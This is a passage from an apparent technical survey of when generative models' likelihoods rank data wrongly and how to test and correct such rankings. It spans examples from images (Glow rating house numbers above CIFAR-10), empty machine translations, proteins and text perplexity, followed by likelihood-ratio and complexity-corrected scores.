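*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* describes such a search. The method generates an image in the usual way until a chosen amount of noise is left. It then removes the remaining noise along a deterministic path, which would lead to the most likely clean image if the data followed a bell curve. Photographs don't, so the method is approximate. At every noise level tested on CIFAR-10, its images still had higher likelihoods than all 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image. The table gives average negative log-likelihoods in bits per dimension, using the best search setting for each model.

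| Training data | Ordinary samples | Images found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.17 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256 × 256 pixels | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 pixels | 0.77 | −1.15 |

For the ImageNet model, the difference of 5.9 bits per dimension is about 50,000 nats per image. The images were blurry when little noise was left at the start of the steered path, cartoon-like when a moderate amount was left, and nearly blank when a lot was left. Ordinary sampling almost never produces such images.

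These results don't prove that the model ranks the images wrongly. Blurry pictures, like low-contrast ones, could have a high true density because they fill so little volume. But the whole 50,000-nat difference could also be an error, and testing the model on held-out photographs would not reveal it.

Guth and colleagues searched more directly by changing the pixels of existing images in 1,000 small steps to raise their log-density. One photograph's log-density rose by about 7,700 nats. The resulting images were generally smoother than the originals and had some visual artefacts. Photographs that already had a high log-density did not improve, perhaps because the search was numerically unstable for them.

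### Text whose likeliest version is empty

Machine translation programs traditionally used beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps only a few candidates at each step. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) replaced it with an exact search for the translation with the highest probability under the model. Every added word lowers a translation's log-probability, so the search can drop any unfinished translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far.

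A translation model assigned its highest probability to an empty German translation for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences. Exact search, which always finds the model's most likely output, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Beam search scored 30.3. Its translations stayed usable because it failed to find the most likely output for 57.7% of the sentences.

Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is a log-probability of −9.2 nats. A good 40-token translation that averages −0.5 nats per token has a log-probability of −20 nats. The empty translation therefore ranks higher, although the model would generate it only once in 10,000 attempts. This is more likely with longer sentences. In the experiment, the empty translation ranked first for nearly every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

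When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most likely ones were still far too short. Dividing the log-probability by the length fixed this. On about half of the test set, exact search then reached a BLEU score of 36.4, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. But improving the top-ranked translation doesn't guarantee that the ones just below it are ranked well. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists the ten most likely translations of one sentence under another model, with the empty translation first and the best one tenth.

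Even a model with no errors can give an empty output the highest probability. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a scientific paper with 2^100 equally good abstracts, and training data that sometimes contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. If the share of bad outputs is ε, each bad output has a probability of ε/10 and each good abstract has a probability of (1 − ε)/2^100. The bad outputs are then the most probable if ε exceeds about 8 × 10^−30. With only 20 good abstracts, ε would have to exceed 1/3.

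Their measurements fit this account. The most likely output of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and many of the other prompts were factual questions with a single answer. For two versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When they searched for the most likely output of a fixed length from a translation model and a story model, the results were mostly fluent if that length was long enough.

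How a model assigns probabilities also affects its rankings. Most language models use the softmax function, which gives every token a nonzero probability, including the end-of-text marker at the start. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) compares softmax with functions that can assign a probability of exactly zero. With softmax, the empty translation outscored the beam search result for 7.5% to 31.7% of sentences, depending on the dataset. With the alternatives, this happened for at most 0.3%. But this doesn't show that the empty translations were errors, because a function that sets small probabilities to zero would also remove translations that are genuine but rare.

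### Repetitive text

Repetitive text is the other common finding at the top of a list sorted by likelihood. In the GPT-2 study, most of the likely samples that were not memorized repeated the same phrase over and over. Only 9% of the texts inspected from the perplexity ranking were memorized, so the ranking was a poor way to find memorized text.

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) shows how such scores arise by repeating a sentence about a peaceful cemetery and recording the probability of each token. Within a few repetitions, the probabilities levelled off close to one. If a 10-token sentence has a negative log-likelihood of 40 nats the first time and 0.1 nats each time after that, 100 copies have a total of about 50 nats, or 0.05 nats per token. Hardly any normal text of that length would have as high a likelihood.

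Real documents contain some long repetitions, so part of this preference may be accurate. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute over whether repetitive output comes from the training text or the trained network. Vera Zúñiga compared 17 models by always choosing the most likely next token given only the previous two. In eight of them, at least 30% of random starts ended in a token that repeated itself forever. Models of similar size trained on the same text collection differed, so the collection alone doesn't determine this behaviour. The result may not carry over to ordinary text, where models use far more than two tokens of context.

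According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), repetition became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved, but severe looping returned in models trained to reason at length. A repeated sentence is therefore still worth including among the controls.

### Quality between the two ends

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues asked 146 crowdworkers to rate the quality of 100 sentences from across a wide range of log-likelihoods, not just the two extremes. Average quality rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 nats and then fell. In one example, a nearly random string of words had the lowest log-likelihood, a sensible continuation of a football report scored −74 nats, and a continuation that repeated the prompt scored −14.

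Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lies above the turning point. Someone who inspected only the most likely sentences would conclude that quality falls as likelihood rises, but for almost everything the model generates, quality rises with likelihood. Stories show a similar pattern. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that, in one collection of human-written stories, the best quality was associated with an intermediate level of uncertainty for 79% of the models tested.

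*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) recommends using probability to filter out bad answers instead of maximizing it. In its experiments, moderate probability thresholds separated correct from incorrect answers best, and accuracy fell when the threshold was very high. This is weaker evidence than the crowdworkers' ratings, because a very strict threshold rejects many correct answers even if the most likely answers are the best.

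Choosing the most likely of a few candidates involves searching for a high score as well as ranking, so the chosen candidate's score tends to be too high. Suppose the true log-probabilities of twenty answers have a standard deviation of 5 nats, and the model's errors are independent with the same standard deviation. The highest score will be about 13 nats above the average, and about half of that difference will be error.

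Evidence is mixed on whether choosing high-probability answers improves accuracy. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that across different questions, more probable answers are often more likely to be correct. Among several answers to the same question, however, probability was a poor guide to correctness. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that favouring high-likelihood sequences made a base model's reasoning about as good as reinforcement learning did. The method samples from a distribution proportional to a power of the model's probabilities, rather than simply searching for the most likely sequence. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to match that distribution more closely, but the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. They attribute the method's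 success to selecting sequences that already have high probability under the base model.

When a list ranks answers to thousands of different questions together, its top and bottom mostly reflect which questions have short or predictable answers. An engineer who plans to keep the most likely of twenty answers to a question should therefore inspect complete sets of twenty, with the scores hidden and the order shuffled.

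## Testing the ranking against known answers

The last check is the closest to how the model is actually used. You collect examples whose correct order you know, score them with the model, and count the pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

The source of the known answers depends on what the ranking is for. A bank can use old payments that investigators have confirmed as fraudulent or honest. An engineer who filters text can ask editors to grade a few hundred documents without seeing the model's scores. Someone who picks the best of twenty generated answers can use questions with known solutions. An auditor can use examples that the developer randomly included in or left out of the training data.

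If the examples fall into two groups, the AUC measures how well the ranking separates them. If they have grades, such as the measured activity of a protein, the usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the model's ranks and the ranks by grade. It is 1 if the two orders agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. Many pairs can be in the wrong order even when the correlation is respectable. For bell-shaped scores, 33% of pairs are in the wrong order at a rank correlation of 0.5, and 14% at 0.9.

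### How many examples the test needs

A useless score has an expected AUC of 0.5, but in a small sample it can look better or worse than that by luck. With m examples in one group and n in the other, its standard error is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

| Examples in one group | Examples in the other | Standard error of a useless score's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 |
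| 20 | 10,000 | 0.065 |

With 100 examples on each side, a score that ranks no better than chance lands between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests. The last row shows that the width of this range depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. A bank with 20 confirmed frauds would narrow the range only slightly by adding more legitimate payments.

For a score that does carry information, you can estimate the error in the AUC from how much it varies when you redraw the examples in each group, with replacement, a thousand times. When you compare two scores, using the same draws for both cancels much of the sampling noise. All of this assumes that the examples are independent, and twenty frauds by one gang using one trick provide hardly more information than a single fraud.

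Mistakes in the known answers also limit the measured AUC. If a tenth of the payments marked as fraudulent are actually legitimate, even a perfect ranking reaches an AUC of only about 0.95. An analyst who reviews only the 1% of payments that the model rates least likely should also measure how many of those are fraudulent.

### House numbers above animals and vehicles

In the best-known test of this kind, Nalisnick and colleagues found the opposite of what they expected. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of street house numbers from SVHN. They also trained a model on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and scored handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives bits per dimension, so lower values mean higher likelihood.

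| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| One uniform colour | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| House numbers or handwritten digits | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Test images from the training source | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,290 nats per image. The whole histogram of house numbers was shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few extreme images did not cause the gap. Glow models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to images from their own training source, and the ImageNet model assigned slightly higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 as well. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder gave the same reversals as Glow on both pairs in the table, so the cause is not specific to flows.

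The ranking was right in the other direction. A Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, and one trained on digits gave clothing images lower likelihoods than digits.

Nalisnick and colleagues then tested several possible causes. House numbers scored slightly worse than CIFAR-10 on the density of the point an image maps to but much better on the volume correction, so the correction seemed the likely cause. But house numbers still scored higher overall in a version of Glow whose correction is the same for every image. They also scored higher throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged.

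### Variance and entropy

Their own explanation rests on how much the pixels vary. Suppose both sources have the same average image, and approximate the model's log-density around it by a quadratic curve. The foreign images' average log-likelihood then exceeds that of the training source by roughly

½ × sum over pixel values of [curvature × (foreign variance − training variance)].

A log-density curves downwards around its peak, so data from a source with less variance scores higher. For the constant-volume Glow, this is true whatever weights training produces, which is consistent with early stopping and averaging failing to correct the ranking.

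Pixel values vary less in the house-number images than in CIFAR-10. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the pixel variances sum to 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels for house numbers, and to 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues also reduced the variance directly by moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both collections rose.

Single-pixel variance probably explains only a small part of the gap, though. A model that fitted an independent bell curve to each pixel value of CIFAR-10 would score house numbers about 270 nats higher because of their lower variance, while Glow scores them 2,290 nats higher. The rest presumably comes from relations between pixels, since smooth surfaces are easier to predict than textured ones. The assumption of equal averages is also rough, because the two collections' averages differ by up to 38 of 256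 brightness levels at some positions.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* gives a more general explanation. The average score of foreign images depends on their entropy as well as their KL divergence from the model, so very predictable images can score well even if the model fits them badly. The paper does not measure the two parts, but figures from Nalisnick and colleagues put bounds on them. A Glow trained on house numbers scores 2.057 bits per dimension on new ones, so their entropy is at most that, apart from sampling error. The CIFAR-10 model scores 2.389 on them, so at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 700 nats per image, is KL divergence. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits house numbers much worse than a model trained on them, but its own CIFAR-10 images take so many more bits per dimension that house numbers still score better.

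A difference in averages does not by itself prove that most pairs are reversed. A later addition to the paper fills this gap with Chebyshev's inequality. If foreign images lead by μ nats on average, and σ² is the sum of the two groups' variances, then

share of reversed pairs ≥ 1 − σ²/μ².

If the groups' mean scores differ by μ = 2,290 nats and each group has a standard deviation of 1,240 nats, at least 41% of pairs are reversed. If the scores are also normally distributed, 90% are reversed, which gives an AUC of 0.10. Choi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.075 for the single Glow model they tested.

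The entropy account relies on the disputed assumption that the true density of house numbers is above zero, and the paper accepts that poor model fit may be part of the cause. Under either explanation, a test should include foreign examples that are simpler than the training data.

### Choosing the comparison sets

The CIFAR-10 model would have looked like an almost perfect detector if tested only against random pixels, but worse than chance if tested only against house numbers. Zhang and colleagues proved that every score is useless against some source of foreign data, so a single comparison set can't show whether a ranking is good in general.

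A good test begins with the sources you expect to meet in use, then adds at least one set simpler than the training data, one more complex, and one with different content but similar complexity. Compressed file size is a convenient measure of complexity for images. Each set needs its own AUC in the report, because an average can hide large differences between sets. For example, AUCs of 1.00 against noise and 0.075 against house numbers average to 0.54.

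A good result against one set may also be weak evidence of how well the model has learned the density. If normal data has density p and foreign data has density r, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, sorting by the ratio p/r catches the most foreign examples at any rate of false alarms. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model whose density is proportional to p/r would therefore beat the exact density p at this task, even though it is wrong about the normal data.

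Their experiment used a trained Glow as the true distribution. A second Glow, trained for only 50 epochs (passes through the data), had a KL divergence of 0.22 bits per dimension from the first, or about 470 nats per image. Yet it separated the first model's images from celebrity faces slightly better than the true density did, because insufficient training had lowered the likelihood of the faces more than that of the first model's images. The second model is the better choice for a developer who only needs to catch faces, but this test would mislead anyone who wants a faithful ranking by density.

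Repeated testing can also make a useless score look good. If you try 20 unrelated useless scores on the same 100 normal and 100 foreign examples, the best of them will reach an AUC of about 0.58 on average. One comparison set should therefore stay unused until all the settings are final. It should come from a separate source, not be a random half of a set already in use, because an adjustment that fixes the ranking for images of house numbers may not help with other kinds of image.

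### Reversals are rare in tables

The image results don't show how often likelihood fails on other kinds of data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran a simple normalizing flow on all 47 tables in the ADBench benchmark, most of which have fewer than 100 columns. They trained it on half the normal rows, tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies, and compared it with 13 other detectors.

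The flow's likelihood had the highest average AUC of the 14 methods, 0.858, and the next best had 0.836. Its AUC fell below 0.5 on only one table, yeast (0.465), and below 0.6 on five. Eight of the 13 other methods also fell below 0.5 on yeast, which suggests that its anomalies are hard for general methods to find.

The average is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose each method's settings to maximize its average AUC on these same tables. The advantage is limited because they tuned the rivals the same way and used one group of settings per method for all 47 tables. Their formal definition of a reversal is less convincing. It requires that most rivals beat the flow and that every rival that does so leads by a minimum margin, set at 0.3 or more in the main analysis. No rival led by more than 0.17 on any table, so no table could have qualified. Lowering the margin to 0.002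 still produced no reversals, but it is easier to interpret the plain count, which is one table out of 47 with an AUC below 0.5.

Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the difference from images. The first is the number of dimensions. If an input consists of d independent parts, the foreign data's average lead grows in proportion to d, while the random spread grows only with √d. If each part gives the foreign data a lead of 0.05 standard deviations, the AUC is 0.39 with 30 parts and 0.05 with 1,024.

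To test this, they split images into roughly independent components, kept only some of them, and trained a flow on those.

| Training source | Foreign source | AUC with 1,024 components | AUC with 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |

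Using fewer components weakened both the reversals and the successful detection in the last row, but none of the reversed cases rose above 0.5. Low dimension can therefore explain why tabular data lacks extreme reversals, but not why likelihood works well on it. For likelihood to work well, the anomalies must also be less predictable than the normal rows or very different from them.

The second reason is that the columns of a table are less strongly related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues estimated the number of directions in which each dataset really varies and divided it by the number of values per example. The ratio was 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four tables. Of the 28 tables on which the flow did not finish first or second, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. This supports the explanation only if a clearly smaller share of the other 19 tables had a ratio below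 0.5.

### Densities of learned features

Density models may give better results on images if they work on features instead of pixels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took a trained image classifier, ResNet-18, and fitted a diffusion model to the values in its last hidden layer. They computed log-likelihoods for images from the training source and from other sources, some similar to it and some very different. For comparison, they fitted a simple bell curve to the same features.

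| Training source | Foreign images | AUC of the diffusion model | AUC of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 0.873 | 0.692 |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 0.917 | 0.754 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 0.762 | 0.705 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.794 | 0.672 |
| ImageNet-200 | Similar | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| ImageNet-200 | Very different | 0.638 | 0.772 |

With features from a classifier, the AUC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 0.933, whereas likelihood had failed badly on the same pair in pixel values. The classifier learned from labels, so its features keep what distinguishes a dog from a lorry and drop much of the fine texture. The improvement is evidence that the choice of representation matters as much as the density model.

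This result did not carry over to ImageNet-200, which has 200 kinds of object. There the diffusion model was close to guessing on similar images, and the bell curve beat it. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or needed longer training. Including a very simple density model in the test takes almost no computing time, and here it exposed the failure. Even with the good AUC of 0.873, a threshold that puts 95% of one group on the correct side puts 58% of the other group on the wrong side.

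Kim and colleagues also got mixed results with a flow on features from pretrained networks. The AUC was 0.953 on data derived from CIFAR-10, 0.584 on data derived from house numbers, and 0.501 on film reviews. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, so the ranking of film reviews was useless even though it wasn't reversed.

Järve and colleagues also prove that density is the best possible detector if the foreign data are spread evenly over the space. In that case r is constant, so the ratio p/r ranks inputs exactly as p does. In pixel space, evenly spread foreign data are images of random noise, and Glow does rank these last. Images of house numbers are not spread evenly over pixel space, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In a good representation, the foreign inputs you expect are spread roughly evenly.

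### Proteins: a better density and a worse ranking

Biologists use likelihood to predict which mutations damage a protein. They train a model on the amino acid sequences of proteins from many species and treat a higher likelihood as a sign that a protein works better. Laboratories can check the predictions by making thousands of mutants and measuring how well each one works.

*Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* (Weinstein, Amin and colleagues, 2022) examines why this works. In standard models of evolution, a sequence's probability is proportional to exp(βf) once enough time has passed for it to become independent of its ancestors, where f is the log of its fitness and β is a positive constant. Ranking by the exact density would then be the same as ranking by fitness. But real species share recent ancestors, so some sequences are common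 only because they had many descendants.

Suppose two harmless mutations occur one after the other in the same lineage, and no living species has the second without the first. The exact density of a sequence with only the second mutation is about zero, even though the protein would work well. Both mutations appear in the training data, so a crude model that treats each position separately gives this sequence a reasonable probability and ranks it correctly. Weinstein and colleagues also prove that more data cannot solve the problem. Two sequences may be similar because they are closely related or because both are highly fit, and even infinitely many sequences would not be enough to tell which without further assumptions.

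The researchers tested the idea on 37 laboratory experiments, scored by rank correlation, and on 97 human genes with variants that doctors had classified as harmful or harmless, scored by AUC. The true density of protein sequences is unknown, so they used a very flexible statistical model that converges to it as data accumulate and gives a range of densities compatible with the data so far. Existing fitness models systematically ranked mutations better than the densities in that range. With few sequences, the test can favour the existing models too easily, so they also checked that the flexible model predicted held-out sequences at least as well as those models and that its results had stabilised.

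They conclude that bigger models and more data won't be enough, because the target distribution differs from the one that produced the data. *Separating selection from mutation in antibody language models* supports this for antibodies. A model that separates a mutation's usefulness from how readily it arises predicted laboratory measurements better than the perplexities of three other language models did.

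Later work on large protein models found the same problem but gives a partly different explanation for it. In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six sizes of ESM2, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on 154 experiments with nearly 487,000 mutations. ESM2 predicts a hidden amino acid from the rest of the sequence, and a mutation's score is the log-probability of the new amino acid minus that of the original. Larger versions assigned natural proteins higher likelihoods, but the version with 650 million parameters ranked mutations better than those with 3 and 15 billion.

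In the protein PTEN, for example, about 20% of mutations are damaging. The smallest model scored nearly all mutations close to zero, and the largest gave most of them strongly negative scores, so neither distinguished the damaging ones well. Both had rank correlations below 0.3 with measured cell growth. The 150-million-parameter model reached 0.55, which still means that 31% of pairs are in the wrong order if the scores are bell-shaped. Across all experiments, the ranking was best when the model gave the original amino acids an average log-probability of about −1.2 nats, or a probability of 0.3.

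Weinstein and colleagues would attribute the decline of the largest models to a more accurate density. Hou and colleagues object that these models don't reliably estimate the density of related proteins. The likelihood a general model assigned to a whole protein did not correlate with the estimate from a model trained only on that protein's relatives. Chance in training also affects the estimates, since five models that differed only in their random seeds disagreed by more than 0.5 nats per amino acid on about 10% of proteins.

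Likelihood ranked mutations fairly well when the largest model's probabilities along the protein agreed closely with those of a model trained on related proteins. The average rank correlation with the measurements was 0.47 in the 69 experiments with close agreement and 0.23 in the 34 with the poorest agreement. Hou and colleagues recommend checking this agreement before relying on a general model, and a simple count of amino acids at each position in related proteins is enough for the comparison.

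These tests compare mutants of the same protein. Rankings of different proteins are harder to trust. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that perplexity follows a direction in the models' internal features that organizes entire biological groups. A ranking of different proteins may therefore mostly reflect which group each belongs to. Rankings within a group can also be misleading. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* warns that models can pick up patterns in the input sequence and raise its likelihood without any gain in fitness, and that transformers are the most vulnerable.

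### Text: perplexity and correctness

The evidence against using a language model's likelihood as a general test of truth is fairly strong. A fluent false sentence can easily be more predictable than a true one containing an unusual name. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the perplexity of generated texts on science topics with their FactScore, a measure of factual accuracy, and found that low perplexity did not predict high accuracy. Models fine-tuned with privacy protection often had lower average perplexity on a topic than the unprotected model, but the unprotected model was more accurate.

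Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that a model can have a nearly perfect average score on an answer it gets wrong. In their example, a transformer has to copy a string of zeros and ones. When the input is long enough, changing one bit hardly affects the model's output probabilities, so if the model confidently copies a string of any length, it must copy a similar string wrongly.

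Suppose a model copying an input of 999 zeros followed by a one gives each of the first 999 correct bits a probability of 0.999, but gives the correct final bit a probability of 0.001. The correct copy has an average negative log-likelihood of only 0.008 nats per bit, but the wrong copy, with a zero at the end, is 999 times as probable under the model. The average is low because the 6.9-nat error on the final bit is spread over 1,000 bits.

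The theorem covers most common transformer designs that generate text from left to right. It proves that such strings exist, but not that they are common in ordinary text. Experiments tested a small transformer and Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. As the strings grew, the average scores of an all-zero string and a string ending in 1 moved closer together, while the probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed. Gemma's results were noisier because it sometimes predicted the end of the answer too early.

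Confidence can also make a better held-out score go with a worse ranking. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, gives its preferred one a probability c every time, and is right in a share a of cases. Its average negative log-likelihood is

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c).

A model that is right 80% of the time with c = 0.8 scores 0.50 nats. One that is right 90% of the time with c = 0.999 scores 0.69 nats, a worse score, even though it puts half as many pairs in the wrong order. Veličković and colleagues followed many versions of a model during training on a related task, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They found that selecting by perplexity gave the wrong version mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

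Likelihood ranks text better when the candidates have nearly the same meaning, as Hu and colleagues found for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A test set for text should therefore include both closely matched pairs and the more varied candidates the model will rank in use.

A model may also rank such a pair correctly for the wrong reason. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that each call a sentence ambiguous. In one pair, the first prompt's sentence has Andrei approach "the person with a green chair", which is ambiguous, while the second says "who had" instead of "with", which is not. The first prompt is therefore true and should have the lower perplexity. The paper also requires most of the difference in perplexity to come from the few tokens that decide whether the prompt is true.

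A model could pass the first part just because "with" is more common than "who had". Adding a reversed pair, in which both prompts call the sentence unambiguous so that the second one is now true, can rule this out. A model that only prefers the more common wording will get exactly one of the two pairs right.

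## Scores that correct the raw density

When a model ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, training a better density model may not fix the ranking. You can instead keep the model and change the score. Many corrected scores compare the model's density with a second quantity that represents the inputs you want to reject. These scores suit anomaly detection and data filtering, but they no longer estimate the density, so the raw log-likelihood is better for ranking examples by their true density.

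### Dividing by a second density

Suppose a bank has fitted one density, p, to honest payments and another, r, to known frauds. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a payment x is

log p(x) − log r(x).

Low values point to fraud. The score doesn't depend on how the bank records its payments, because a reparametrization divides both densities by the same volume factor, |det J(x)|, which cancels in the ratio. The exact density of the lognormal amounts from before ranks 0.368 above 1 in the original units but below 1 on the logarithmic scale. If frauds are also lognormal, but with logarithms centred on 1 instead of 0, the log ratio is 0.5 − log x, so 0.368 scores 1.5 nats and 1 scores 0.5 nats in either representation.

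By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, p/r is the best possible score if p and r are the true densities. Suppose the bank flags every payment with p/r below some threshold c, and compare this rule with any rival that raises the same number of false alarms. The payments that only the ratio rule flags have the same total probability under p as those that only the rival flags. But r is greater than p/c for the payments that only the ratio rule flags, and at most p/c for those that only the rival flags. The ratio rule therefore catches at least as many frauds as the rival.

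The ratio can rank examples better than an exact density. In the earlier example, with normal data centred on 0 and foreign data centred on 2, the log ratio is 2 − 2x, so it ranks lower values as more normal. Its AUC is 0.921, against 0.855 for the exact density. Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show why this holds more generally. The odds that x is foreign are r(x)/p(x) times the overall odds of meeting a foreign input, so p(x) alone doesn't determine them.

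Ranking by raw density is the special case in which r is uniform. The choice of representation then determines the background, because a distribution that is uniform in one representation is not uniform in another. A bank that ranks payments by the density of raw amounts in effect assumes that frauds are spread evenly over amounts, while one that uses the density of log amounts assumes that frauds are equally common in every doubling of the amount.

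The background model may include normal data without harming the order. If a share w of the background is normal and the rest is foreign, the ratio becomes

p / (w·p + (1 − w)·r) = 1 / (w + (1 − w)·r/p),

which still rises whenever p/r rises. This is convenient, since people seldom have a clean sample of everything they want to reject. The main versions of the method differ in what they use instead.

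### A background trained on damaged data

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognize DNA from bacteria that a classifier had never seen. They trained an autoregressive model on 250-letter fragments from 10 classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The log-likelihood separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on a fragment's share of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria and isn't specific to the training classes.

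To remove this influence, they trained a second model of the same design on copies of the training data in which they replaced a random share of the letters, usually 10% to 20%, with other letters. This destroys specific patterns but leaves much of the overall composition. The method assumes that an input has independent background and informative parts, and that both models predict the background equally well. Under these assumptions, the background cancels in the ratio of the two models' likelihoods.

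The AUC for bacteria, the most realistic of the three tests, rose to 0.755. It rose more in the other two, from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against handwritten digits and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. In the clothing experiment, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood, so the digits had scored well because they are mostly black.

### Subtracting the compressed length

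A file compressor can also serve as the background. Compressing an image x to L(x) bits is like assigning it a probability of 2^(−L(x)). *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) subtracts this length from the model's negative log-likelihood in bits. Reversing the sign makes familiar images score high, and the score is then the number of bits the model saves compared with the compressor. Here is an example with invented numbers.

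| Image | Bits under the model | Compressed length | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| House number (foreign, plain) | 7,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Ship (familiar, detailed) | 11,000 | 15,000 | 4,000 |
| Gravel (foreign, detailed) | 16,000 | 21,000 | 5,000 |

The raw log-likelihood ranks the house number above the ship because the house number needs fewer bits. Subtracting each image's compressed length from its bit count puts the ship above the house number, as intended, but also moves the gravel from last place, where it belonged, to first.

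Serrà and colleagues pooled images from a dozen datasets and found a correlation below −0.9 between a CIFAR-10 model's log-likelihoods and the compressed lengths used to estimate complexity. Ranking the images by file size alone would have given almost the same order. With Glow and a compressor called FLIF, the correction raised the AUC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950 and for traffic signs from 0.609 to 0.931. With PixelCNN++, it lowered the AUC for a collection of small ImageNet photographs from 0.642 to 0.589.

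These figures are probably too favourable, because Serrà and colleagues compared foreign images with the images the model had trained on. In their control, new CIFAR-10 images should have been indistinguishable from the training images, but Glow's raw score separated them with an AUC of 0.564 and the corrected score with 0.618. The correction removes much of the variation between images but leaves the advantage that the model gives its training examples, which therefore has more effect on the ranking.

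The gravel problem also occurs in practice. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit applied the correction to a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10. The raw score separated random noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly, but subtracting the length of each image's PNG file reduced the AUC to 0.032. The autoencoder's average scores for noise and CIFAR-10 differed by only 1.86 bits per dimension, compared with 5.33 for Glow, so the difference in file size outweighed the difference in scores.

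### A broad image model as the background

Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, found that Glow models trained on different image collections rank images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96. Most of the log-likelihood comes from local features, such as smooth patches, that all photographs share. They therefore trained the background model on 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small pictures. Subtracting this model's log-likelihood should remove the shared part.

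The AUCs below are for a Glow model trained on each source, before and after subtracting different backgrounds.

| Training source | Foreign images | Raw score | PNG | Broad Glow | Broad PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
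| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The background model works best when it has the same design as the main model. PixelCNN++ fits CIFAR images much better than Glow does, but its advantage is smaller on images of house numbers. Subtracting its score from Glow's therefore lowers the scores of CIFAR images relative to those of house numbers because the two designs differ. Even when both models have the same design, the corrected score hardly separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whose images have similar texture but show different objects.

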